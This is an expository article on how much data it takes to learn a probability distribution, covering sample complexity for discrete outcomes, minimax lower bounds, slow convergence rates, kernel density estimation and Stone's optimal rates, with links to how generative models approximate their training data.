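# How much data it takes to learn a probability distribution, and why generative models reproduce theirs only approximately

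## What it means to recover a distribution from data

Distribution learning is the problem of working out a probability distribution from a finite number of examples. Statisticians have studied it for most of a century, usually under the name density estimation, and generative models have since made it a practical matter. A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or pages of text, and produces new items of the same kind. Image generators and the language models behind chatbots are familiar cases. The people who train these models want new items that could have been in the collection, with each kind appearing as often as it would if more examples were gathered from the same source.

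How closely a program can recover a distribution depends on the number of examples, how varied the items are, and what its designers can safely assume about them. Statistics gives nearly exact answers for simple cases and limits that no method can beat for complicated ones. For data with very many dimensions, such as million-pixel pictures, the general limits are so severe that no conceivable training set would be large enough. Yet trained models produce convincing pictures and text, so real data must have structure that is missing from the general case. Even so, the models match their target only approximately.

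### A die and three distributions

Around the middle of the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. *Wolf's Dice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the rolls of the white die. A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53. Wolf's white die showed a one 3,246 times, a two 3,449 times and a six 3,932 times. The count of sixes is more than eleven standard deviations too high, so the die was lopsided. The remaining question is how lopsided it was.

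Suppose each face of the die has a probability that Wolf does not know and that stays the same from roll to roll. These six probabilities are the population distribution. Suppose also that no roll influences another, so that the rolls are independent draws from the population distribution. Wolf's record is the training set, and its size is n, here 20,000. The empirical distribution gives probability 1/n to each recorded roll, so a six, which came up 3,932 times, gets 3,932/20,000, or 0.1966. A second set of 20,000 rolls would have come from the same population distribution but given a slightly different empirical distribution.

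A program can imitate the die by printing a number from one to six each time it runs. The distribution of its outputs is the model distribution. A programmer could make it equal to the empirical distribution, to that of a fair die, or to anything in between. In a large neural network, the parameters determine the model distribution. Nobody writes it down as a table, and the usual way to learn about it is to run the program many times.

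### Replaying the training set

"Reproducing the training distribution" may mean matching the empirical distribution or the population distribution. Matching the empirical distribution takes no learning, since a program can store the training set and print a randomly chosen entry. For Wolf's die, this program would also approximate the population distribution well, because 20,000 rolls are plenty for six faces. But if the population is a million equally likely sentences and the training set contains 1,000, the program matches the empirical distribution perfectly and gives no probability to at least 999,000 of the sentences. The limits that statisticians prove concern the population distribution.

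A program that only replays its training data can look flawless if it is tested across many training sets. Suppose that someone collects a fresh training set before every run and lets the program print one entry from it. Each of the million sentences then has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) avoids this problem by holding the training set fixed before comparing the program's outputs with the population, which in one of the paper's illustrations is the set of all valid Python programs. This matches how people use a trained model, since its training set no longer changes.

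Ordinary training goals favour replaying the training examples. Maximum likelihood, a common one, selects the model that gives those examples the highest probability. If any model is allowed, that is the empirical distribution. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) notes this for discrete data. The training goal of diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise, has a similar best solution. A model that covers the rest of a large population must therefore fit its training set less than perfectly.

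### The population behind photographs and text

We can check an estimate of a die's probabilities by rolling the die more times. We can't do the same for photographs or web pages, because no mechanism draws them at random from a fixed distribution. For these, "the population" usually means the much larger set of pictures or pages that the same collection method could have found if the software had followed other links or started a week later. In practice, researchers set aside a random part of the collection before training and test the model on it, as a substitute for the population.

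Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, object to treating such a distribution as real. They accept it as a useful idealisation for gambling devices, whose frequencies are stable, but not for most social data. One of their examples is a forecast of whether a person in the United Kingdom with certain attributes will commit a crime within a year. If only a few people share those attributes, the "true" probability can change greatly when the population covers twenty years instead of ten. In another example, only three people in the whole population have a certain very favourable credit profile, and two of them happen to default. A sensible lender would not want to learn that the probability of default for this profile is two thirds.

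Photographs and long passages of text are an extreme case of the same difficulty, since almost every one occurs only once. Taken literally, the population is a huge list of items with equal frequencies. A modeller wants a smoother distribution that also gives probability to pictures nobody has taken, but the data do not determine how much smoother it should be.

The objection matters less for the limits themselves. Höltgen and Williamson replace the abstract distribution with a finite population and draw the training set from it without replacement. They prove a version of a classical theorem, showing that for classifiers from a sufficiently restricted family, the error on the training set is close to the error on the rest of the population for all but a small share of possible training sets. When the population is far larger than the training set, drawing without replacement is almost the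 same as drawing independently, so results about independent draws carry over. Independence is harder to justify for web data, because sites copy one another and a photographer may post ten shots of one scene. A count of n examples therefore overstates how much information they contain.

### Densities, estimators and samplers

A die has a finite list of outcomes, each with its own probability. A quantity such as a waiting time can take any value in a range, and each exact value has probability zero. Such a quantity has a density, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten minutes, the density is 0.1 per minute, and the probability that it arrives in any given three-minute stretch of that time is 0.3.

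An estimator is any rule that turns a training set into a guess at the population distribution. Counting how often each face of a die comes up and dividing by n is an estimator, and so is always answering that the die is fair, regardless of the data. Shalizi (2024), in *Estimating Distributions and Densities*, recalls a theorem that the share of observations below any given value converges to the true share, for all values at once. But the empirical distribution is still an awkward guess for continuous data, because it gives probability zero to every gap between neighbouring observations, where we expect new ones. A histogram fixes this by dividing the range into bins, counting the observations in each and spreading their probability evenly across the bin.

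Kalavasis and colleagues define a generative model as a sampler, a program that turns random bits into an item but need not be able to compute that item's probability. A language model can both sample and compute probabilities, because it calculates a probability for each next piece of text, and the product of these is the probability of the whole passage. Some image generators produce only the image, without its probability. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the two abilities are not computationally equivalent in general, so a distribution may have an efficient sampler but no efficient way to compute probabilities, or the reverse.

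### Three distances between distributions

Judging how close a model distribution is to the population distribution requires a measure of the gap between them. Three measures are common, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a parcel takes one day to arrive with probability 1/2, two days with probability 1/4 and three days with probability 1/4, and three models give different forecasts of the delivery time.

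| | One day | Two days | Three days | Total variation distance | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | | | |
| Model A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.25 days |
| Model B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.5 days |
| Model C | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.5 days |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Under model A the event "the parcel takes one day" has probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, and no other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.25. The distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, which is quicker to calculate. The two calculations agree because both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess on some outcomes equals the total shortfall on others.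 Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes *Density Estimation* give both forms, with an integral in place of the sum where the data have densities. Some authors leave out the halving, so published figures can differ by a factor of two. Below, "summed error" means the sum before halving.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log-loss from forecasting with the model instead of the population's own probabilities, when the data follow the population. The log-loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. In symbols, KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is the population's probability and q the model's. For model A, the extra loss is ln 2, or 0.693, on the half of parcels that take one day and minus 0.693 on the quarter that take two, which averages to 0.173 over all parcels. Model C's divergence is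 infinite because it gives probability zero to an outcome that happens a quarter of the time. The order of the two distributions matters. If model C were the truth and the population's probabilities were the forecast, the divergence would be 0.304.

Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For model A, a quarter of the probability must move by one day, and for model B, a quarter must move by two days. The other two measures give both models the same score because they don't account for which outcomes are near each other. Wasserstein distance requires a sensible notion of nearness between outcomes, which exists for days but hardly for the faces of a die.

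The program that replays 1,000 of a million sentences has a total variation distance of at least 0.999 from the population and an infinite KL divergence. Its Wasserstein distance could still be small if every sentence in the population were close to one in the training set.

### How many samples k outcomes take

If a die with k equally likely faces is rolled n times, the observed frequency of any one face is the average of n zeros and ones, each of which is a one with probability 1/k. The variance of that average is (1/k)(1 − 1/k)/n, a little under 1/(kn), so the frequency is typically off by about √(1/(kn)). Summed over all k faces, the error is about √(k/n). For a fixed number of rolls, this total grows with k because the number of faces grows faster than the error on each face shrinks. Bringing the summed error down to ε takes about k/ε² rolls.

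Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, proves that the expected total variation distance between the empirical and population distributions is at most ½√(k/n) for every distribution on k outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are equally likely. This follows because a face with probability p has a typical error of at most √(p/n), and the sum of the square roots of k probabilities is largest, at √k, when all of them are equal. For Wolf's white die the bound is 0.009. The recorded frequency of "two or six" is 0.369, which is 0.036 above the one third expected from a fair die. That gap is about four times the bound, so the record is easily long enough to show the bias.

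Canonne's second proof bounds the chance of a large error, not just the average error. If the empirical distribution is further than ε from the population, then at least one event has a frequency that exceeds its true probability by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the fluctuations of averages), the chance of this for any single event is at most exp(−2ε²n). An event is any set of faces, so there are 2^k events, and the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2^k exp(−2ε²n). That bound equals δ when n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²). The required number of samples grows in proportion to k because it depends on the logarithm of the number of events. For any six-sided die, about 36,000 rolls are enough to estimate the distribution to within 0.01 in total variation distance with 95% confidence.

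A large k requires a lot of data. Han and colleagues mention that the Chinese script has at least 80,000 characters. Learning a distribution over 80,000 characters with a summed error of 0.1 requires roughly 8 million independent draws. There are 6.4 billion possible pairs of characters, and learning their distribution to the same accuracy requires roughly 640 billion draws.

### The worst case and the best estimator

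So far, k/ε² is only the number of samples that counting needs, and a better estimator might need fewer. Ruling that out requires a sound way to compare estimators. An estimator that always answers "fair" has no error on a fair die, so comparing estimators on a single distribution is useless. Statisticians therefore fix a class of distributions, here all distributions on k outcomes, and judge each estimator by its expected error on the distribution in the class that is hardest for it. The smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve is the minimax risk. The rate is how fast this error falls as n grows, written as a power of n.

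For a fixed number of outcomes k, Han and colleagues show that the minimax risk in summed error approaches √(2(k − 1)/(πn)) as the sample size n grows, and that the empirical distribution attains this limit, including the constant. The error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. They also show that if n grows more slowly than k, no estimator's worst-case error goes to zero.

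No estimator can recover every distribution over k outcomes to within error ε from far fewer than k/ε² samples. One hard family of distributions starts with equal probabilities and groups the outcomes into pairs, then raises one member of each pair by a small fraction ε and lowers the other by the same fraction. An estimator has to work out which member of each pair was raised. This is like telling whether a coin lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Only about 2n/k of the n samples fall into any one pair, so if n is well below k/ε², every estimator gets a fixed share of the pairs wrong, and its summed error stays on the order of ε. Assouad's lemma, a standard result that Canonne cites, turns this argument into a proof.

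The best estimator depends on how distance is measured. Ten rolls of a fair die contain no six about 16% of the time. The empirical distribution then gives a six probability zero, so its KL divergence is infinite, even though its total variation distance may be tolerable. The old remedy is to add one to each face's count. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reviews the results on this method, whose expected KL divergence after n samples is at most (k − 1)/n for every distribution on k outcomes, within a factor of about two of the best possible. Small KL divergences behave like squares of total variation distances, so this 1/n rate describes much the same progress as the n^(−1/2) rate for total variation.

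All of this relies on a known, finite k. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) reports that with infinitely many possible outcomes and no further assumption, no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every distribution. A cap on the entropy, which is the average log-loss of a forecaster who uses the true probabilities, restores a weak guarantee. Han and colleagues show that if the entropy is at most H, the minimax risk falls only as H/ln n, so halving it means squaring the size of the training set, for example from a million examples to a trillion.

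## Limits that hold with no assumptions

### Two coins that produce nearly the same record

No finite number of tosses determines a coin's probability of heads exactly, because a slightly different coin could easily have produced the same record. Suppose a gambler has a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability 1/2 + δ, for some small δ > 0. The gambler tosses it n times and must say which kind it is.

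KL divergence measures how much evidence each toss supplies. With the fair coin as the truth and the biased one as the forecast, it is ½ ln[(1/2)/(1/2 + δ)] + ½ ln[(1/2)/(1/2 − δ)] per toss, which simplifies to −½ ln(1 − 4δ²), or about 2δ² when δ is small. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, it is about 0.0002 per toss. Log-losses add over independent tosses, so the divergence between the two coins' n-toss records is about 2nδ².

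By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, so the distributions of the two coins' records are at most δ√n apart. Any rule for naming the coin amounts to a set of records for which the gambler answers "biased". The chance of wrongly answering "biased" is the set's probability under the fair coin, and the chance of wrongly answering "fair" is one minus its probability under the biased coin. The set's two probabilities differ by at most δ√n, so the two chances of error add up to at least 1 − δ√n. If δ is 1/(2√n), they add up to at least one half.

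For n = 10,000 this δ is 0.005, so the gambler has to distinguish a 50% chance of heads from a 50.5% chance. The fair coin gives 5,000 heads on average and the biased one 5,050, each with a standard deviation of about 50. The best rule is to answer "biased" when more than 5,025 tosses land heads. This threshold is half a standard deviation from either average, so the rule is wrong about 31% of the time with either coin. The table shows how quickly the task becomes easier for larger biases.

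| Biased coin's chance of heads | Its average number of heads in 10,000 tosses | KL divergence between the records | Best rule's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 5,010 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 50.5% | 5,050 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 51% | 5,100 | 2 | 16% |
| 52% | 5,200 | 8 | 2.3% |

The same difficulty limits how accurately anyone can estimate the coin's probability. Whenever an estimate is less than 0.0025 from the truth, the gambler can identify the coin by choosing whichever of 50% and 50.5% is nearer to the estimate. Every rule fails at least 31% of the time on one of the two coins, so every estimator misses by 0.0025 or more at least that often on one of them. Quadrupling n halves the bias that is this hard to detect, so the worst-case error cannot fall faster than 1/√n.

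The same limit applies to photographs and text, because any yes-or-no property of an item behaves like a coin flip. If the share of photographs in a population that show a person could be either 50% or 50.5%, no training method can reliably reproduce the right share from only 10,000 photographs.

### When the truth is on a short list

In the argument above, the two coins' probabilities of heads get closer together as n grows. If the biased coin's probability instead stays at 51%, the best rule's chance of mistaking one coin for the other falls from 16% after 10,000 tosses to 2.3% after 40,000 and about 1 in 30,000 after 160,000. A gambler who names the right coin then knows its probability of heads exactly, because the gambler knew both possible values from the start.

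Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, describe a method that works for any finite list of candidate distributions. For every ordered pair of candidates, the method defines an event containing all outcomes that are more probable under the first candidate than under the second. It then compares each candidate's probabilities for these events with their frequencies in the training set, and selects the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest.

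Suppose the list has ten candidates, any two of them are at least 0.1 apart in total variation distance, and the population distribution is one of them. The method can then choose wrongly only if some event's observed frequency differs from its true probability by at least 0.05. Otherwise, the true candidate and the selected one would both give some event a probability less than 0.05 from its observed frequency while differing from each other by at least 0.1 on that event, which is impossible. There are 90 events, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of a wrong choice from n examples is at most 180 exp(−0.005n). With 2,000 examples, this bound is below 1%.

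If the true distribution is not among the candidates, the method's error is at most three times that of the best candidate, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Devroye and Györfi give an example in which the true density is uniform between 0 and 1. One candidate is uniform between −1 and 1, and its total variation distance from the truth is 0.5. The other is the true density shifted slightly, say to between 0.01 and 1.01, so its distance is only 0.01. A single observation below 0.01 makes maximum likelihood choose the worse candidate, because the better one gives that observation a density of zero. With 1,000 observations, at least one is almost certain to fall below 0.01.

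The possible settings of a neural network also form a finite list, because a computer stores each parameter with a limited number of digits. This does not help in practice, because the list is enormous, neighbouring settings give almost identical distributions, and the population distribution may not be on it.

### Why density estimates are biased

The observed frequency of heads is an unbiased estimate of a coin's probability of heads, meaning that its average over all possible training sets equals the true probability. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function* (1956) proved that densities have no unbiased estimator.

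His proof starts by supposing that an unbiased density estimator exists. It would turn n observations into a nonnegative function whose average over training sets equals the true density at every point, for every continuous density. Integrating this function from a to b would then give an unbiased estimate of the probability that an observation falls between a and b. The order of the observations carries no information, so we can assume the estimator ignores it. The only order-independent unbiased estimate of this probability is the fraction of observations between a and b. The function's integral over every interval would therefore have to equal the fraction of observations inside it. But as an interval shrinks around a single observation, the fraction stays at 1/n while the integral of any function shrinks to zero.

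A histogram's bars are flat, so it lowers the distribution's peaks and fills in its valleys for every training set. Statisticians call this shared error bias. Narrower bins reduce it, but each bin then contains fewer observations, so the heights of the bars vary more from one training set to the next. This variation is called variance. Averaging the histograms from a thousand independent training sets of n observations would remove most of the variance but none of the bias.

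Rosenblatt also calculated the mean squared error of several estimators, which falls as n^(−4/5) for densities with enough derivatives. He ended the paper by asking whether another estimator could reach 1/n. Boyd and Steele (1978), in *Lower Bounds for Nonparametric Density Estimation Rates*, proved that no estimator, whatever its form, can improve on a rate of 1/n for the mean integrated squared error. This is the squared gap between the estimate and the density, integrated over all values and averaged over training sets.

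The two coins help explain the 1/n. Consider the uniform density between 0 and 1, and another density that is 1 + 2δ on the left half and 1 − 2δ on the right half. An observation in the left half corresponds to heads. The integrated squared difference between the two densities is 4δ², so any estimate has an integrated squared error of at least δ² for one of them. With δ = 1/(2√n), n observations are too few to tell reliably which density produced them, and every estimator has a mean integrated squared error of at least about 0.08/n for one of the two. An estimator that always answers "uniform" has no error on the uniform density, but for a fixed δ, more data never reduces its error on the other.

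### Distributions that no estimator can follow

For a die, few estimates do better than the empirical distribution. For continuous data, its total variation distance from the population distribution is 1, however many observations there are. The event that a new value equals one of the n recorded values has probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under any continuous one. The theorem that Shalizi recalls still holds, because it concerns only the share of values below a threshold, whereas total variation distance covers every event, including those chosen after seeing the data.

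Devroye and Györfi proved in 1990 that no estimator works for every distribution. For any estimator, there is a distribution from which its total variation distance stays at 1/4 or more, however large the sample.

The proof uses numbers with infinitely many digits after the point, each of them 0 or 1. Each digit position has a hidden switch. If the switch is off, the digit is always 0. If it is on, the digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other digits. The probability that the digit is 0 is therefore 1 when the switch is off and 1/2 when it is on, and any estimate of that probability is at least 1/4 away from one of these values. To get closer than 1/4 to the true distribution in total variation distance, an estimator has to be right about every switch.

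A single 1 in a position proves that its switch is on. If all n observations have a 0 there, the switch is probably off, but a switch that is on also produces n zeros with probability 1/2^n. If a fair coin sets each switch, the best guess about any one switch is wrong with probability 1/2^(n+1). For ten observations, that is one in 2,048, or about ten mistakes among the first 20,000 positions. More observations make mistakes rarer, but there are infinitely many positions, so at least one mistake is certain at every n. Since this is true for random settings, the estimator must fail for at least one particular setting.

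These distributions are unusual. When infinitely many switches are on and infinitely many are off, no single number has positive probability, but the distribution also has no density, because all its probability lies on a set whose total length is zero.

### Every density, but at no guaranteed speed

When a distribution has a density, a kernel estimate approximates it by placing a small bump of probability on each observation and adding the bumps together. The L1 error of such an estimate is the summed error with an integral in place of the sum. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *The L1 Convergence of Kernel Density Estimates*, gave conditions under which this error converges to zero, even if the density is not continuous.

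*A Course in Density Estimation* (Devroye, 1987) gives the exact condition for kernel estimates to converge. As n grows, the width of the bumps must go to zero, but slowly enough that the number of observations within reach of each bump grows without limit. Kernel estimates converge for every density if they meet this condition and for none if they don't. The result covers jagged densities because every density has a smooth one close to it in L1. A sample from the jagged density is like a sample from the smooth one with a small fraction of the observations replaced, and replacing one of n observations changes the summed error of a kernel estimate by at most 2/n.

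Devroye's theorem also shows that, once n is large enough, the chance of an L1 error above any fixed level falls exponentially with n. How large n must be depends on the unknown density. Devroye (1983) proved in *On arbitrarily slow rates of global convergence in density estimation* that no estimator can remove this dependence, even for densities on the interval [0, 1] that never exceed 2.

A construction from Devroye's 1987 book shows the difficulty. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal cells and toss a fair coin for each. If the coin lands heads, the density is 2 on the left half of the cell and 0 on the right half, and tails swaps the halves. Every cell has probability 1/M. One observation in a cell reveals how its coin landed. In an empty cell, the two possible densities differ by 2/M in summed error, so any guess is off by at least 1/M on average. The probability that a cell is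 still empty after n observations is (1 − 1/M)^n, so the expected summed error over all M cells is at least (1 − 1/M)^n.

With a million cells, this lower bound is 0.999 after a thousand observations and 0.37 after a million. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the uniform density has a summed error of exactly 1. For any n, if there are enough cells, no estimator can do much better than that. The minimax risk over all densities on this range with height at most 2 therefore does not fall as n grows.

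This argument uses a different density for each n, since ten million observations are enough to reveal nearly all of a million coin tosses. A single density that stays difficult needs cells of many sizes. Half of the range can hold one block of equal cells, the next quarter a block of much smaller cells, the next eighth a block of even smaller cells, and so on. The error from a block stays above a third of the block's probability until n is about one divided by the probability of a single cell. If the block with an eighth of the probability has a trillion cells, the expected summed error stays above 0.045 until n reaches eight trillion. Later blocks can have any number of cells, so the error can fall more slowly than any sequence named in advance.

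These figures are averages over the coin tosses, and it is harder to find one outcome of the tosses that is bad for every n. Devroye's 1983 theorem gives a density for which the expected error exceeds the named sequence at infinitely many sample sizes, but the estimator could still do well at the sizes in between. Birgé's *On Estimating a Density Using Hellinger Distance and Some Other Strange Facts* (1986) ruled this out. For any estimator and any sequence that goes to zero and stays below a fixed constant, it constructs a density on which the expected error exceeds the sequence at every n.

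*Another proof of a slow convergence result of Birgé* (Devroye, 1995) gives a short proof for decreasing sequences that start at 1/32 or lower. Such a sequence can still be close to 1/32 when n reaches a trillion. The difficult density depends on both the estimator and the sequence, and a kernel estimate that satisfies the width condition still converges to it.

### What an assumption must do

A guaranteed learning speed requires an assumption about the density. Birgé's difficult densities can be made infinitely differentiable by rounding the edges of the steps inside each cell. Assuming smoothness therefore guarantees no speed unless the assumption also limits how steep the density can be. A limit on the slope excludes the difficult densities with very fine cells, because a density cannot then climb from 0 to 2 within a millionth of the range.

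Devroye's 1987 book calls a class of densities "fat" if its minimax risk does not go to zero as the sample grows. Some fat classes look restrictive. The class of densities with limits on every derivative is fat if the variable's range is unbounded, because the probability can be divided among a huge number of low, gentle bumps, each of which could be in either of two places. The class of densities that never increase from zero onwards and never exceed 1 is fat for a similar reason.

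Even a good initial guess at the whole density may be impossible to improve with data. Suppose a statistician knows only that the true density is within a summed error of 0.1 of some known density. Devroye proves that no estimator has a worst-case expected error below 0.1, so by this measure the statistician can do no better than return the known density and ignore the data. The true density could differ from the known one by fine ripples, and a finite sample cannot show which way they go.

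Under some combinations of assumptions, the minimax risk does go to zero as the sample grows. This is true of densities on the interval from 0 to 1 with a known limit on their slope, densities on that interval that never increase and have a known maximum height, and normal distributions with unknown mean and variance.

The data cannot always confirm such an assumption. Devroye and Lugosi (2002), in *Almost sure classification of densities*, consider a statistician who guesses, after each new observation, whether the density has a certain property. Some procedure makes only finitely many wrong guesses about whether the density stays below a given height, whatever the density is, but no procedure can do this for continuity.

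A statistician who assumes nothing about the distribution can still calculate an error bound from the data. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* derives such bounds for discrete distributions and shows that they are, in a precise sense, the best possible. The bounds depend on the sum of the square roots of the observed frequencies, which is small when a few outcomes make up most of the sample. The sum is largest when every observation is different, as with photographs and long passages of text, and the bound is then useless.

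## Smooth densities and the cost of each added dimension

Limiting how sharply a density can change guarantees a rate at which it can be learned. The rate depends on how smooth the density is and on its dimension, d, which is the number of values that describe each item. A delivery time has one dimension, a position on a map has two, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, because each pixel has three colour values. For a density with s derivatives of limited size, the best estimator's worst-case error after n observations shrinks about as fast as n^(−s/(2s+d)). With s = 2, this is n^(−2/5) in one dimension, a little slower than the n^(−1/2) for a die. In 100 dimensions it is n^(−1/52), so halving the error takes about 4.5 quadrillion times as many observations.

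### The kernel estimate

The kernel estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each observation, reaches this rate. For observations X₁, …, Xₙ, its value at a point x is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ h^(−d) K((x − Xᵢ)/h),

where the kernel K is the shape of the bumps and integrates to 1, and h is their width. The factor h^(−d) keeps the total probability of each bump at 1/n, whatever its width.

Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, derives this formula from the histogram. In one example, he draws two histograms of 107 eruption lengths of the Old Faithful geyser, with the same bin width but different starting points for the bins, and the two peaks look farther apart in one than in the other. To avoid depending on the starting point, he makes every point the centre of its own bin and counts the observations within a distance h of it. This is the same as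 placing a flat box on each observation and adding up the boxes. Replacing the boxes with rounded bumps removes the jumps from the estimate.

The width of the bumps matters far more than their exact shape. Ledl (2004), in *Kernel Density Estimation*, reports that in one dimension even boxes or triangles need less than 10% more data than the best shape. Silverman generated 200 points from a density with two peaks and estimated it with widths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Bumps that are too narrow produce spurious detail, and those that are too wide merge the two peaks into one.

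### Choosing the width

The error from a given width depends on the density's smoothness, s. For s = 1, the density changes by at most L times the distance moved, where L is a fixed number. For s = 2, the slope changes by at most L times the distance, which limits the curvature. For larger s, the same limit applies to the derivatives of order s − 1.

Averaged over all possible training sets, the kernel estimate at x equals a weighted average of the true density around x. In one dimension this average is ∫ K(v) p(x + hv) dv. For s = 2, we can expand the density around x:

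p(x + hv) ≈ p(x) + hv p′(x) + ½h²v² p″(x).

If the bumps are symmetric, the slope term cancels, because its contributions from the two sides of x are equal and opposite. The curvature term remains, so the bias is about ½h²σ²p″(x), where σ² is the variance of the kernel. Doubling the width h therefore quadruples the bias.

For smoother densities, a suitable kernel also cancels the curvature term and later terms, which leaves a bias of order h^s. Such a kernel has to be negative in places, so the estimate can fall below zero. McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, notes that replacing the negative values with zero fixes this without affecting the rate. Near the edge of the data's range, the bias is of order h even for smooth densities, unless the statistician corrects for the bumps that spill over the edge.

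The variance depends on how many observations lie near x. Suppose the bumps are boxes, so the estimate at x is the number of observations in a cube of side h around x, divided by nh^d. The expected count is about nh^d p(x). The variance of the count is no larger than its mean, so the variance of the estimate is at most about p(x)/(nh^d). Other bump shapes change this bound only by a constant factor.

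The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The table shows both parts for a case we can calculate exactly, estimating the peak height of a standard normal density from 1,000 observations with normal bumps. All figures are percentages of the true height.

| Width of the bumps | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
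| 0.2 | −1.9% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | −4.2% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | −7.2% | 2.9% | 7.7% |

In general, the mean squared error is a constant times h^(2s) plus another constant times 1/(nh^d). Narrower bumps shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Up to constant factors, the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)). The typical error is then of order h^s, or n^(−s/(2s+d)).

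In one dimension with s = 2, the mean squared error falls as n^(−4/5), as in Rosenblatt's calculation. For smoother densities, s is larger and the exponent 2s/(2s+1) is closer to 1, so the rate approaches Boyd and Steele's limit of 1/n.

The formula for the best width involves s and constants that nobody knows in advance. Statisticians commonly choose the width by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate width, they remove one observation at a time, build the estimate from the others and check how much density it gives to the removed one. They then select the width with the best average result. According to Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes, Stone proved in 1984 that for any bounded density, the error with this width approaches the error with the best possible width as n grows.

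Duplicates make the method fail. If an observation appears twice, removing one copy leaves the other in the training set, and narrower bumps give that position a higher density, so cross-validation selects a width of zero. Collections of photographs and web pages contain many duplicates, so anyone applying the method to them would have to remove the duplicates first.

### Stone's theorems

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that no estimator of a density at a single point has a faster rate than the one the width calculation gives for the kernel estimate. His theorem assumes that the true density is a known density, positive at that point, multiplied by 1 + g, where g is an unknown function between −1 and 1. Near the point, g differs from its Taylor polynomial by at most a fixed multiple of the distance raised to the power s.

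Stone calls n^(−r) the optimal rate if it meets two conditions. First, for every estimator and every positive constant c, the worst-case chance of an error above c·n^(−r) stays away from zero as n grows, and it approaches 1 as c shrinks to zero. Second, some estimator makes this chance approach zero as c increases. He shows that r = s/(2s+d) meets both, using a kernel-type estimator for the second.

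The theorem also covers derivatives, with exponent (s − m)/(2s + d) for a derivative of order m. In ten dimensions with s = 2, the error in the density falls as n^(−1/7), but the error in its slope falls only as n^(−1/14). Estimating the slope to the same accuracy therefore takes the square of the sample size needed for the density.

We usually want to estimate the whole function, not just its value at one point. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone (1982) proved that the same rate holds for the error over a fixed bounded region when estimating a regression function, which gives the average of an outcome for each combination of d measurements, such as the average price of houses with given features. The rate is the same whether the error is an average of absolute differences, squared differences or any higher power, but for the largest error anywhere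 in the region, n/ln n replaces n. Carnegie Mellon's notes give the matching result for densities: over the class of densities with smoothness s, no estimator's worst-case integrated squared error falls faster than n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

### Ripples that no estimator can read

The lower bound comes from a construction like Devroye's, with a coin toss for each cell, but the ripples are gentle enough to satisfy the smoothness assumption.

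Take the uniform density on the d-dimensional unit cube. Cut each side into m equal parts, which divides the cube into m^d cells. In each cell, add a ripple that raises the density in one half, lowers it by the same amount in the other, and fades to zero at the cell's edges. The total probability is still 1. Flip a fair coin for each cell to choose which half goes up.

The smoothness assumption limits the height of the ripples. A ripple of height a has to rise and fall within a distance of 1/m, so its slope is about a·m, its second derivative about a·m², and its derivative of order s about a·m^s. The derivative of order s must stay below a fixed limit, so a can be at most about m^(−s).

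An estimator has to work out from the data which half of each cell went up. Each observation in a cell is like the toss of a coin whose chance of heads differs from one half by about m^(−s), so it provides evidence of order m^(−2s), measured by KL divergence. About n/m^d observations fall into each cell, so the total evidence about its ripple is of order n/m^(2s+d). If n is below about m^(2s+d), every estimator gets a fixed share of the cells wrong. Its error in each of these is about m^(−s), so its average error over the cube is also of order m^(−s).

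The argument works for any m, but the bound is strongest with the fewest cells whose contents still cannot be determined from the sample. Then m is close to n^(1/(2s+d)), which makes the error n^(−s/(2s+d)). The kernel estimate achieves this rate, so the two calculations match.

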